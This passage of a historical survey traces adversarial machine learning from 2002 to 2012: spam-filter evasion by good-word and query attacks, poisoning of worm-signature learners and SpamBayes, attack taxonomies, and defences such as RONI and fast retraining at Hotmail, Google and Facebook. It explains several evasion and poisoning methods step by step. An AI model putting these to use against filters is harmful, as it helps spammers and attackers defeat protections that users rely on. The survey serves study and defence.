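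The share tip in the toy filter has a gap of 6. Adding "campus" lowers the score by 4, adding "university" by 3, misspelling "start" by 2, and misspelling any of the other four words by 1. No single change is enough, but adding both "campus" and "university" lowers the score by 7, to −1. If every change counts equally, the message needs at least two changes to get past the filter, one fewer than the spammer in Biggio's example made.

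The third move depends on the fact that the owner can also calculate the camouflage. When a message x′ arrives, it may be exactly what the sender first wrote, or it may be the camouflage of some other spam. The new filter adds up these possibilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The probability for legitimate mail stays the same, because honest senders don't camouflage anything.

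Suppose a spammer adds "campus" and "university" to the share tip, making a message of seven words. Suppose also that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that in a million messages of each kind, three legitimate messages and one spam would contain exactly these seven words without any tampering. The first filter compares one with three and lets the message through. But the million spam messages would also include, say, 500 copies of the original share tip, and the spammer will turn all of them into this message. The new filter counts those copies too, so it compares at least 501 spam messages with three legitimate ones and blocks the message.

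This analysis assumes that each player knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer also knows every weight in the first filter. The spammer does not know that the owner will respond, so he prepares only for the first filter. The owner knows that the spammer will choose the lowest-cost camouflage and that the original training mail was clean.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the two filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

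| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty well-chosen words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the new filter completely countered this attack. In the two tests with added words, it also blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two for the ordinary filter. A legitimate message that looks like spam is less suspicious if a real spammer would have disguised it.

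The first result is more convincing than the second. It shows how badly an ordinary filter can do against an opponent who knows its weights, although the legitimate mail all came from linguists and must have been unusually rich in words that never occur in spam. The new filter's recovery depended on a simulated spammer who behaved exactly as the filter was designed to predict. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that in practice neither side would know the other's costs precisely.

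They also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning new weights each time from the filter's latest classifications. When the spammer could only add words, the game never stabilized. Words that worked in one round appeared in so much spam that the filter treated them as signs of spam in the next. The spammer then dropped them, and they stopped being signs of spam. The new filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

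### Finding the cheapest message by trial

Spammers usually don't know a filter's weights, but they can send it messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much an attacker can achieve that way. Daniel Lowd was at the University of Washington, like Dalvi's group, and did part of the work as a visitor at Microsoft Research, where Christopher Meek worked. The warnings therefore came partly from inside Microsoft, which ran Hotmail, one of the largest mail services.

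Their attacker has a message that would be ideal for selling the product, but the filter blocks it. The attacker also has one message that passes, knows which features the filter might use, and can submit any message and see whether it passes. Each change to the ideal message has a cost:

cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ* is the value of feature i in the ideal message, xᵢ is its value in the altered one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The task is to find the lowest-cost message that passes the filter, or one that costs nearly as little, using a number of queries that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole filter.

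Lowd and Meek proved that this is possible for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The proof is simplest when features can take any value, like the amount of a payment. The attacker starts from a blocked example and changes its features one by one to match the example that passes. When the verdict flips, the last feature changed must have mattered. The attacker adjusts that feature until the example lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. From there, a feature with half the weight of another needs twice the change to flip the verdict, so measuring these changes reveals the relative weights. The lowest-cost way across the boundary is then to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. This gets the attacker as close to the lowest possible cost as desired, and extra precision requires few extra queries.

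Words are harder because each is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot move a message gradually to the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But if all changes are equally bad for the attacker, he can use a simple procedure to find a passing message with at most twice as many changes as necessary, without knowing the weights.

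Suppose the toy filter's attacker knows that a message containing only "university" and "campus" passes. This message differs from the share tip in all seven words, since it lacks the tip's five and adds two of its own. The attacker restores the five missing words one at a time, and the message passes each time, although the hidden score rises from −7 to −1. Removing "university" gets the message blocked, so the attacker puts it back, and the same happens with "campus". The message now differs from the share tip only by the two added words. The attacker tries to replace both changes with a single one by removing the added words and misspelling one of the original five, but all five attempts fail. After 12 trial messages, the attacker has found the passing version with the fewest changes without learning any of the filter's weights.

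In this example the attacker finds the best possible message, but the method guarantees only that the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is because if some passing message had fewer than half as many changes, at least one of them would lower the score more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined. The attacker would have swapped those two changes for that one and continued.

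To test the procedure, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them jointly to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. The simulated attackers could add or obscure any of about 23,000 dictionary words. In the median successful run, they needed 23 changes to get a message past the naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past the maximum entropy filter. Even the worst results used only 50 percent more changes than the optimum.

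But the attacker needed many queries to disguise a single message, with a median of 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a first word that mattered, though Lowd and Meek thought starting from another pair of messages would probably solve this. They had designed the procedure to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries.

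### Lists of good words

A list of words that could disguise many different messages would be more useful to a spammer. Lowd and Meek's companion paper from 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past the same two kinds of filter.

They began with passive attacks. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, as Graham-Cumming had also found, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but in most cases a message would have needed more than 1,000 of them. Only 100 had defeated SpamBayes, perhaps because Wittel and Wu had removed the words typical of spam from their list. The best passive method was to pick words much more common in ordinary English than in spam, by comparing a public spam archive with news articles or other texts.

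In the active attacks, the spammer first finds a message that the filter barely blocks, then adds one dictionary word and resends it. If the message now passes, the word is good. The spammer can stop after finding enough good words, or use more queries to find the best ones. The table gives the number of words needed under each method, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
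|---|---|---|
| Passive, best choice of texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures for passive attacks overstate how well a spammer would do, because a spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which word list to use. Old Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where a message would have needed 735 words. For posts from Usenet, an early discussion network, the reverse was true.

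The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31 percent less spam, but it was much easier to defeat with queries. This was because its weights were larger, and a word with a very negative weight can cancel out a lot of evidence of spam. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the spammer needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. They expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate.

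Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10 percent of legitimate mail, a rate that would be intolerable in a real mail service. They attributed part of it to users who had labelled messages wrongly. When they briefly tried 5 percent, the filters were even more vulnerable, so the higher rate doesn't seem to have exaggerated the danger.

These experiments weaken Graham-Cumming's reasons for calling active attacks impractical. Ten thousand messages are too many for one victim, but Lowd and Meek suggested that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails delivered. They thought even 10,000 queries might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Blocking remote images also doesn't help when the spammer can open an account behind the same filter and check its inbox. So POPFile's users were fairly safe, but a big provider with one filter for everyone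 had more reason to worry. However, Lowd and Meek did not attack Hotmail's own filter, and their simulation did not model how a provider might respond to an account that receives thousands of nearly identical messages.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the lists of best words cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87 percent and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99 percent. They then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, including spam disguised by the same attack, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. But the experiment did not let the spammer search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, "and hope!", that a provider could retrain its filter faster than spammers could find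 new lists.

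## Poisoned training data and the general question, 2005 to 2012

Frequent retraining, the remedy Lowd and Meek proposed, requires a steady supply of new examples, and in computer security attackers supply many of them. Over the next few years, researchers worked out what attackers could do by choosing those examples carefully. They began with programs that learn to recognize computer worms, then asked whether any learning system can be secure.

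### Learning from a worm's own traffic

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, usually through a flaw in widely used software. Firewalls can block a worm with a signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm's traffic and in little else. Analysts wrote most signatures by hand, but a fast worm could spread too quickly for them to keep up. Several research groups therefore built programs that learn signatures from network traffic.

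In 2005, *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, presented such a program for polymorphic worms, which change their bytes with every copy. These worms still have to keep a few short strings constant, because the exploit doesn't work without them. Polygraph finds these strings by comparing suspicious traffic with normal traffic, then combines several of them into a signature.

A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own program, Polygraph. *Paragraph* pointed out that most learning algorithms are designed for examples from an indifferent source, such as nature, or from a helpful teacher. Polygraph had a "malicious teacher", because the worm's author also wrote the examples it learned from.

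Polygraph's simplest signature lists all the strings that every worm sample contains and blocks any traffic that contains the whole list. Suppose a worm's author adds 400 meaningless strings to every copy. Polygraph lists all 400, along with the few strings the worm needs to work. The worm then leaves out one of the 400, so new copies no longer match. When Polygraph catches one of these copies, it removes the missing string from the list, and the worm leaves out another. The signature doesn't block the worm until Polygraph has seen 400 samples.

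Newsome and colleagues calculated the damage for a million vulnerable machines and a defender who watches 1,000 internet addresses. The worm picks its targets at random, so each time it hits a watched address, it has also reached about one in a thousand of the machines it has not yet infected. Without the extra strings, Polygraph needs about five samples, and by then the worm has infected

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent

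of the machines. With the extra strings, Polygraph needs 400 samples, and the worm infects

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent

This calculation assumes that each new signature reaches every machine instantly, so a real defender would have done worse. The worm has to detect when the signature changes, but a simpler version of the attack removes that requirement. Each copy includes each meaningless string with a probability of 99.9 percent, and the worm still infects 30.5 percent of the machines. Newsome and colleagues also implemented this version with a real exploit for a web server, and the results matched their formula.

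Polygraph could also build a naive Bayes classifier, like the ones in spam filters. The classifier resisted the meaningless strings because its alarm threshold was based on the scores of normal traffic, where those strings never appear. So Newsome and colleagues used strings that do appear there. Suppose ten strings always occur together, in a kind of request that makes up 5 percent of normal traffic. Each copy of the worm carries three of the ten, chosen at random. Each string then occurs in 30 percent of worm samples and 5 percent of normal ones, so the classifier multiplies its estimate of the odds of a worm by six for each one present. Suppose the strings the worm needs multiply the odds by 10,000. A copy of the worm scores 10,000 × 6³, or about 2 million, but a normal request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, so any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks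 those normal requests.

These attacks work even if every label is correct. Every sample labeled as a worm in Polygraph's training data was a worm, so checking the labels more carefully would not have helped.

### Decoys

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues had attacked Polygraph a few months earlier by corrupting the labels, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006). In their scheme, an infected machine sent each new target a harmless decoy along with the worm. Many systems that gathered suspicious traffic kept everything a suspicious machine sent, so the decoy ended up among the worm samples.

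For one type of decoy, Perdisci and colleagues used the text "Firefox/0.10.1", which identified an early version of the Firefox browser and occurred in about 12 percent of the web requests they had recorded on a university network. They cut the text into overlapping nine-character pieces, such as "Firefox/0" and "irefox/0.", and scattered the pieces through the decoys. Polygraph's Bayes classifier counted each piece as a separate sign of a worm. A request from a real Firefox user contained all six pieces, so it could score higher than the worm itself.

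Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80 percent of its suspicious traffic was random noise. Perdisci and colleagues found that 50 percent could make its signatures useless if the noise consisted of deliberate decoys, one per worm. Matsumoto had made much the same point about fingerprint readers, arguing that a buyer could learn little from their error rates with honest users about how well they resisted forgers.

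Perdisci and colleagues ran their tests on a version of Polygraph they wrote from the published description, because the original was not public. Newsome and colleagues replied that a defender could avoid the decoys by accepting a sample only if it took over a program on a monitored machine. Such monitoring makes a server much slower, and Perdisci and colleagues had argued that it would miss worms that attack the operating system. Neither side disputed that the learning algorithm itself could be fooled.

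Another attack made a signature learner block innocent traffic. Autograph, an earlier system, looked for machines that were scanning the network and learned to block whatever they sent next. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues recount in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok showed an attacker could deliberately scan the network and then send ordinary-looking requests. Autograph would then learn to block similar requests from everyone.

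All these attacks exploited particular designs, so a better design might have escaped them. Venkataraman, Blum and Song addressed this objection in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008). They proved limits on how quickly any algorithm that extracts such patterns can find a correct signature when an adversary supplies misleading samples.

But Newsome and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that nobody had yet widely deployed a system that learned worm signatures. Few companies therefore had reason to act on these results, unless the same problem affected the learning systems they did use.

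### A general classification of attacks

Barreno and colleagues, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had already asked the general question in March 2006. They classified attacks on any learning system along three axes:

- Influence. An attack is causative or exploratory, depending on whether it changes the training data.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
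- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack will settle for any of a large class. This axis is a continuous scale.

Taking the two ends of each axis gives eight kinds of attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated them with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages that contain the words of a future advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept them | Put ordinary words into spam, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail |
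| Exploratory | Misspell or replace the words that give a spam away | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

Each of these attacks can be targeted or indiscriminate. For example, a spammer may want to block one company's mail or as much mail as possible. In the example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't distinguish the two messages.

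The classification showed how heavily earlier work had concentrated on one type of attack, the exploratory attack on integrity. The mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors and the good-word attacks on spam filters were all of this type, and Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the known attacks by actual spammers tended to be as well. Exploratory attacks on availability had the fewest examples, and the one in the table does not require a learning system. Barreno and colleagues suspected that someone who wanted to disrupt a service without touching its training data would find easier ways to do it.

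The 2010 paper also turned the classification into a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses how to alter the data, and the resulting errors determine what each side gains or loses. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a third type of security violation, in which an attacker uses the system's answers to discover confidential information about the people whose data trained it.

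### How far an attacker can move a detector

The 2006 paper also calculated how much effort it takes to poison a very simple anomaly detector. The detector treats each event as a point in space and averages all the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance R of this average and raises an alarm at anything farther away. The attacker wants it to accept a point well outside this range, so he submits points at the edge of the range, on the side nearest his target. Each one pulls the average slightly towards the target.

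If the detector already has N points, the attacker's first point moves the average by R/(N + 1), the second by R/(N + 2), and so on. To move it a distance of D times R, the attacker needs M points, where

1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) = D

For large N, this gives approximately

M = N(eᴰ − 1)

With 1,000 points already in the average, moving it by R takes about 1,700 more. Moving it three times as far takes about 19,000.

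This result is encouraging for the defender, because the effort an attack requires rises exponentially with the distance, even when the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. But the result holds only if the detector never discards old data. Huang and colleagues pointed out that such a detector also adapts less and less to innocent changes.

Barreno and colleagues were less definite about defences. They suggested penalizing complicated functions during training, so that the learner depends less on fitting each example exactly. A defender could also test the system on a set of known intrusions after each retraining, or shift the decision boundary at random so that attackers don't know how far they have to move it. The defender could also pretend that a certain intrusion gets through and wait for someone to try it. They called all this "speculative work"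 and left its effectiveness in practice to future research, so a company that read the paper in 2006 would have found a clear account of the danger but no defence ready to install. They also expected drawbacks, because a random boundary causes more ordinary errors and a more constrained learner adapts less well.

### A dictionary sent as spam

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues in the Berkeley group tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a free spam filter in real use, with more than 700,000 downloads. Wittel and Wu had already evaded the same filter with common words. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it has received.

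The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its header. The filter always learns the attacker's messages with their correct label, spam. This makes the attack more realistic, because the attacker does not have to trick anyone into mislabeling a message.

The dictionary attack works like the spammer's attack on "campus" and "university" in the toy filter, but it targets a whole vocabulary. Each message contains tens of thousands of words, and SpamBayes learns to treat all of them as signs of spam.

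Before some smoothing, SpamBayes gives each word w the score

N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_H and N_S are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training data, and N_H(w) and N_S(w) count those that contain the word w. The score is 0 for a word that occurs only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word that occurs only in spam.

Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "actuary" occurs in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. The attacker then sends 101 messages that contain it, which raises N_S to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 101. The new score is

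5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 10) ≈ 0.91

A word that used to be a perfect sign of legitimate mail is now a strong sign of spam.

The same 101 messages hardly affect a common word. If "meeting" occurs in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. Huang and colleagues explained that the attack succeeds anyway because most words are rare. A typical message contains several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear in the next day's mail.

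Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages (39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam) based on the emails of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, plus the attacker's messages. One attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussions, which include slang and common misspellings. With 101 Usenet attack messages, about 1 percent of the training data, SpamBayes marked 36 percent of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure".

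The 2010 paper repeated the test with a smaller training set of about 1,000 messages, and the attacker again contributed 1 percent of them. The table shows what happened to legitimate mail, in percent.

| Words in the attack messages | Accepted | Marked "unsure" | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 2.5 | 0 |
| English dictionary | 66 | 23 | 12 |
| Usenet words | 47 | 29 | 24 |
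| Every possible word | 4.6 | 12 | 83 |

An attacker could not really send every possible word, but the last row shows the most that the attack could achieve.

The figure of 1 percent makes the attack look smaller than it was. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that 204 attack messages contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as the 10,000 original messages combined, so the 101 messages must have contained more than three times as many. A simple length limit would have kept them out of the training data. Nelson and colleagues wrote that an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this. The experiment shows convincingly that SpamBayes had no protection of its own against poisoning. It is weaker evidence about mail services that screen messages in other ways before their filters learn from them. SpamAssassin, another popular filter, used a similar learning method, but only as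 one part of a larger system.

### Blocking a competitor's bid

The focused attack needs fewer words because it aims at a single message. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. If the customer's filter learns from this spam, it may block the bid.

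In the experiment, the attacker sent 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and guessed each word of the bid with a fixed probability. Guessing 30 percent of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60 percent of the target messages. When the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misjudged 32 percent of the targets. Guessing half the words is plausible because some bids follow a standard template. However, a customer might well notice hundreds of strange messages about one company.

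### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains a small filter twice, with and without a new message, and tests both versions on mail whose correct labels are known. If adding the message causes substantially more errors, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

In the first experiment, RONI rejected every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. Each dictionary message caused the small filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. In the larger 2010 test, RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3 percent of honest mail. After that, the filter accepted 95 percent of legitimate mail, down from 97, but caught 87 percent of spam, up from 80, apparently because some honest messages had confused it.

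The defence did much worse against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages, and the filter still misjudged about four fifths of the targets. The test mail contained nothing like the bid, so the damage didn't show until the bid arrived. RONI also increased the training time about a hundredfold, though Barreno and colleagues had not tried to make it efficient. They warned that it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter most needs to learn from.

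A second defence reset the thresholds for spam and legitimate mail after each round of training. This stopped SpamBayes from blocking legitimate messages outright, but the filter then marked nearly all spam as "unsure".

### Poisoning a little more each week

Attackers can also use poisoning to hide a later attack. Huang and colleagues describe attacks on a detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic across the links of a large network. The detector is meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overwhelms a target with traffic. Before such an attack, the attacker adds useless traffic along the planned route, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

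Normally the detector missed about 4 percent of such attacks. After the attacker increased the average traffic on the links by 10 percent for a week, the detector missed 28 percent. A patient attacker could start with very little useless traffic and add slightly more every week. The detector discarded abnormal traffic before retraining, but each week's traffic passed this filter because the detector had been trained on the previous week's. Huang and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" attack. With increases of 5 percent a week, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks.

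The researchers defended the detector more successfully than they had defended SpamBayes against the focused attack. They replaced the detector's statistical method with one that gives less weight to extreme values, which substantially reduced the effect of the poisoning.

### One altered digit

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used calculus to find the most harmful training example. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A small change to one training example usually moves this boundary smoothly, so an attacker can calculate which change would do the most damage.

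The attacker starts with a copy of a real example, gives it the wrong label and trains the classifier on it. A separate set of examples then serves to measure the damage:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here yₖ is the correct answer for the k-th example, either +1 or −1, and f(xₖ) is the classifier's score for it. An example adds nothing to L if the classifier classifies it correctly by a large enough margin. The attacker changes the poisoned example slightly in the direction that increases L fastest, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until L stops rising.

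Biggio and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, training classifiers on 100 images each to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, adding one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The method gradually changed a 7 labeled "1" into something between the two digits, which did much more harm than an unaltered 7 with the same wrong label.

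Kearns and Li's theorem implies that an adversary who controls one training example in 101 can force an error rate of about 1 percent on any algorithm. A standard classifier's error rate rose by more than ten times that amount, although a single poisoned image would have had less effect in a larger training set.

Unlike the Berkeley group's attacker, the attacker in this experiment knew the training data and could choose the label of the poisoned image. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but suggested that an attacker could use similar data instead. They considered the need to control the label an important practical limitation, because the users of a spam filter decide for themselves what is spam. Images of digits also made the attack easier, because an attacker can change any pixel directly. With email, he would still have to write a message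 that produces the features he has calculated.

### A small field with industrial sponsors

By 2012 the researchers had regular places to meet. The 2007 workshop on learning in adversarial environments was part of NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began in 2008. Huang and colleagues' paper grew out of a talk that Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave there in 2010, and it still described adversarial machine learning as "an emerging field". In 2012, specialists also held a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The community was small; Blaine Nelson, for example, co-wrote the Berkeley papers of 2006, 2008 and 2010, the 2011 paper and the work on support vector machines.

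Some of the researchers worked in industry. Brad Karp was at Intel Research when he co-wrote Polygraph, and Ling Huang of Intel Labs and Benjamin Rubinstein of Microsoft Research helped write the 2011 paper. Companies also helped pay for the work. The acknowledgements in the 2008 paper on SpamBayes list Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and the security vendor Symantec among the sponsors, and the 2010 paper adds Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Amazon's cloud business and eBay.

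Security companies and large online services therefore had access to this research and had even helped to fund it. This is only weak evidence that their engineers knew about it, because the companies were funding whole research centres that worked on many other subjects. Fewer of the sponsors were ordinary companies that just used machine learning, though the tyre maker Pirelli was one.

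## The practitioners' case: cheaper attacks and layered products

Many of the engineers who ran spam filters and abuse-detection systems thought about attackers every day but made little use of the academic research. In essays and papers from 2002 onward, they argued that attackers use the cheapest method that works, which is seldom an attack on the trained classifier itself. They added that the classifier is only one layer of a product, that engineers can retrain it quickly, and that working on rare attacks leaves less time for stopping common ones.

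### Words that work like passwords

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham considered attacks on his spam filter when he published its design in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He wrote that anyone proposing a filter must be able to say how well spammers could get past it if they knew exactly how it worked. Dalvi and colleagues analysed much the same question two years later.

Graham's filter gives each word a probability between 0 and 1 that a message containing it is spam. It picks the fifteen words in the message whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

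P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

Suppose a message contains seven words that each have a spam probability of 0.99. If the other eight words are mildly innocent, with a probability of 0.4 each, the combined probability is still almost exactly 1. If those eight words each have a probability of 0.01 instead, the combined probability drops to 0.01 and the message gets through. So a spammer needs words that are common in the recipient's own mail and almost never occur in spam. For Graham, one of these was the programming language "Lisp", which he called "a kind of password for sending mail to me". Such words differ from person to person, so discovering Graham's would not help a spammer reach anyone else.

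Graham also pointed out that spammers are businessmen. At best about 15 people in a million responded to a spam, so spamming was profitable only because sending email cost almost nothing. A spammer could get past the filter by reducing the sales pitch to a bland sentence and a link, but fewer people would respond. In a second essay that December, *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to send a message to 250 million addresses. He calculated that if filters cut the response rate by a factor of 100, that service would be worth $220.

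The economic argument is sound, but the argument about passwords depends on each user having a personal filter. In the December essay, Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to start everyone with a filter trained on all their users' mail instead of making users train their own from scratch, because the few people who respond to spam were probably also the ones who wouldn't bother to train a filter. But such a filter has the same passwords for everyone until users retrain it, and Lowd and Meek later showed how a spammer could find them.

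### "Impractical or defeatable"

By 2006 companies that sold spam filters disagreed publicly about whether added words could defeat a filter like Graham's. Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that the attacks worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that they had little effect. Graham-Cumming called all these attacks "Bayesian poisoning", including evasion attacks, which only disguise a message.

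Graham-Cumming reviewed the published attacks and tried a new one that was poisoning in the strict sense. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 of the 3,000 spam messages a filter has learned from. An attacker then sends 300,000 more spam messages, each containing a different meaningless word. The original word now occurs in 0.3 percent of spam instead of 33 percent, so it is much weaker evidence that a message is spam. In Graham-Cumming's test, the attacker had to send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and about seven of those would have got through anyway. The filter also became slightly better at recognizing legitimate mail.

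Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Regular retraining helped, and so did denying spammers any feedback, including notices of undelivered mail. He still thought researchers should keep looking for attacks so that they would find them before spammers did.

Five months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) described an attack that took little effort. They found that POPFile, Graham-Cumming's own filter, counted every repetition of a word, so a spammer could take a very common word that was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam and repeat it until it outweighed everything else in the message. They expected this to work 50 to 80 percent of the time, because that was the proportion of common words counted as innocent in long-time users' records. The spammer didn't need to know anything about the recipient. If a user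 reported the message as spam, POPFile would also start to count an ordinary word as more typical of spam.

Limiting how often the filter counts a word would have stopped the attack. This supports Graham-Cumming's view that such attacks could be defeated, but not all of them were impractical. The example also suggests that engineers may judge what is practical only by the attacks already tried.

### Hotmail, Google and Facebook

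Large online services could respond much faster than the author of a free program. The first learning filter Microsoft shipped was trained on 20 people's mail and then left unchanged for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

In 2003, 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail hid words from the filter by writing letters as numeric codes, which the recipient's mail program turned back into letters. Honest senders rarely do this, so filters started treating the codes as a sign of spam, and by 2004 spammers had abandoned the trick. Another trick, which split words with invisible formatting, was harder to detect and grew from 7 to 15 percent of spam over the same period. Fast retraining therefore defeats a disguise that leaves a distinctive trace, but it may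 not defeat one that takes many forms. Some of Hotmail's new techniques also did well in tests on old mail, but spammers found ways around them within a week of their introduction.

Hotmail used other defenses alongside its learning filter. Mail services also blocked the addresses of known spam senders and compared new messages with known spam. If a spammer found a wording that got past the learning filter and sent it to millions of people, it would soon become known spam. The spammer therefore had to vary each copy while making sure every version still got past the filter. The good-word experiments did not include this second obstacle.

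Google's advertising business used people as one layer of its defenses. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) described how Google blocked advertisements for counterfeit goods, scams and malicious software. Many models scored each advertisement. When their confidence was high, the system accepted or blocked the advertisement automatically, and trained experts reviewed some of the uncertain cases. The experts could also write rules by hand. These rules accounted for less than 4 percent of the system's effect, but Google could use them against a new kind of attack within minutes of discovering it.

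Sculley and colleagues discussed the academic work in two sentences. They called Dalvi and colleagues' method of modelling the adversary "problematic in real-world settings". They also wrote that human review made the system harder to reverse-engineer by trial, the approach Lowd and Meek had proposed. This is plausible, because Lowd and Meek's attacker submits many examples close to the decision boundary, where a model is least certain and a person is most likely to look, but Sculley and colleagues reported no test of it.

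They did take poisoning seriously. They decided against letting anonymous users decide which advertisements were bad, because dishonest advertisers could have corrupted the results. Instead, they paid experts to label the training data and had other experts check a sample of the labels.

In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011) explained most fully why speed mattered more to a service than a model that was hard to fool. Facebook's system checked 25 billion actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. The paper divided each contest with an attacker into four phases. First, the attack goes unnoticed; second, Facebook detects it and prepares a response; third, the response takes effect; and fourth, the attacker notices and changes method. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker does damage, and lengthen the last two.

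Facebook could let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so that the attacker took longer to notice the block. This also spoils the feedback that an attack like Lowd and Meek's requires. Where possible, Facebook based its decisions on features that were hard to change, which made the next attack harder. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but sending it from many different internet addresses may require a network of hijacked computers. Dalvi and colleagues had also modeled the difficulty of each change as a cost to the attacker, but Facebook could tell which changes were hard without calculating the attacker's best move.

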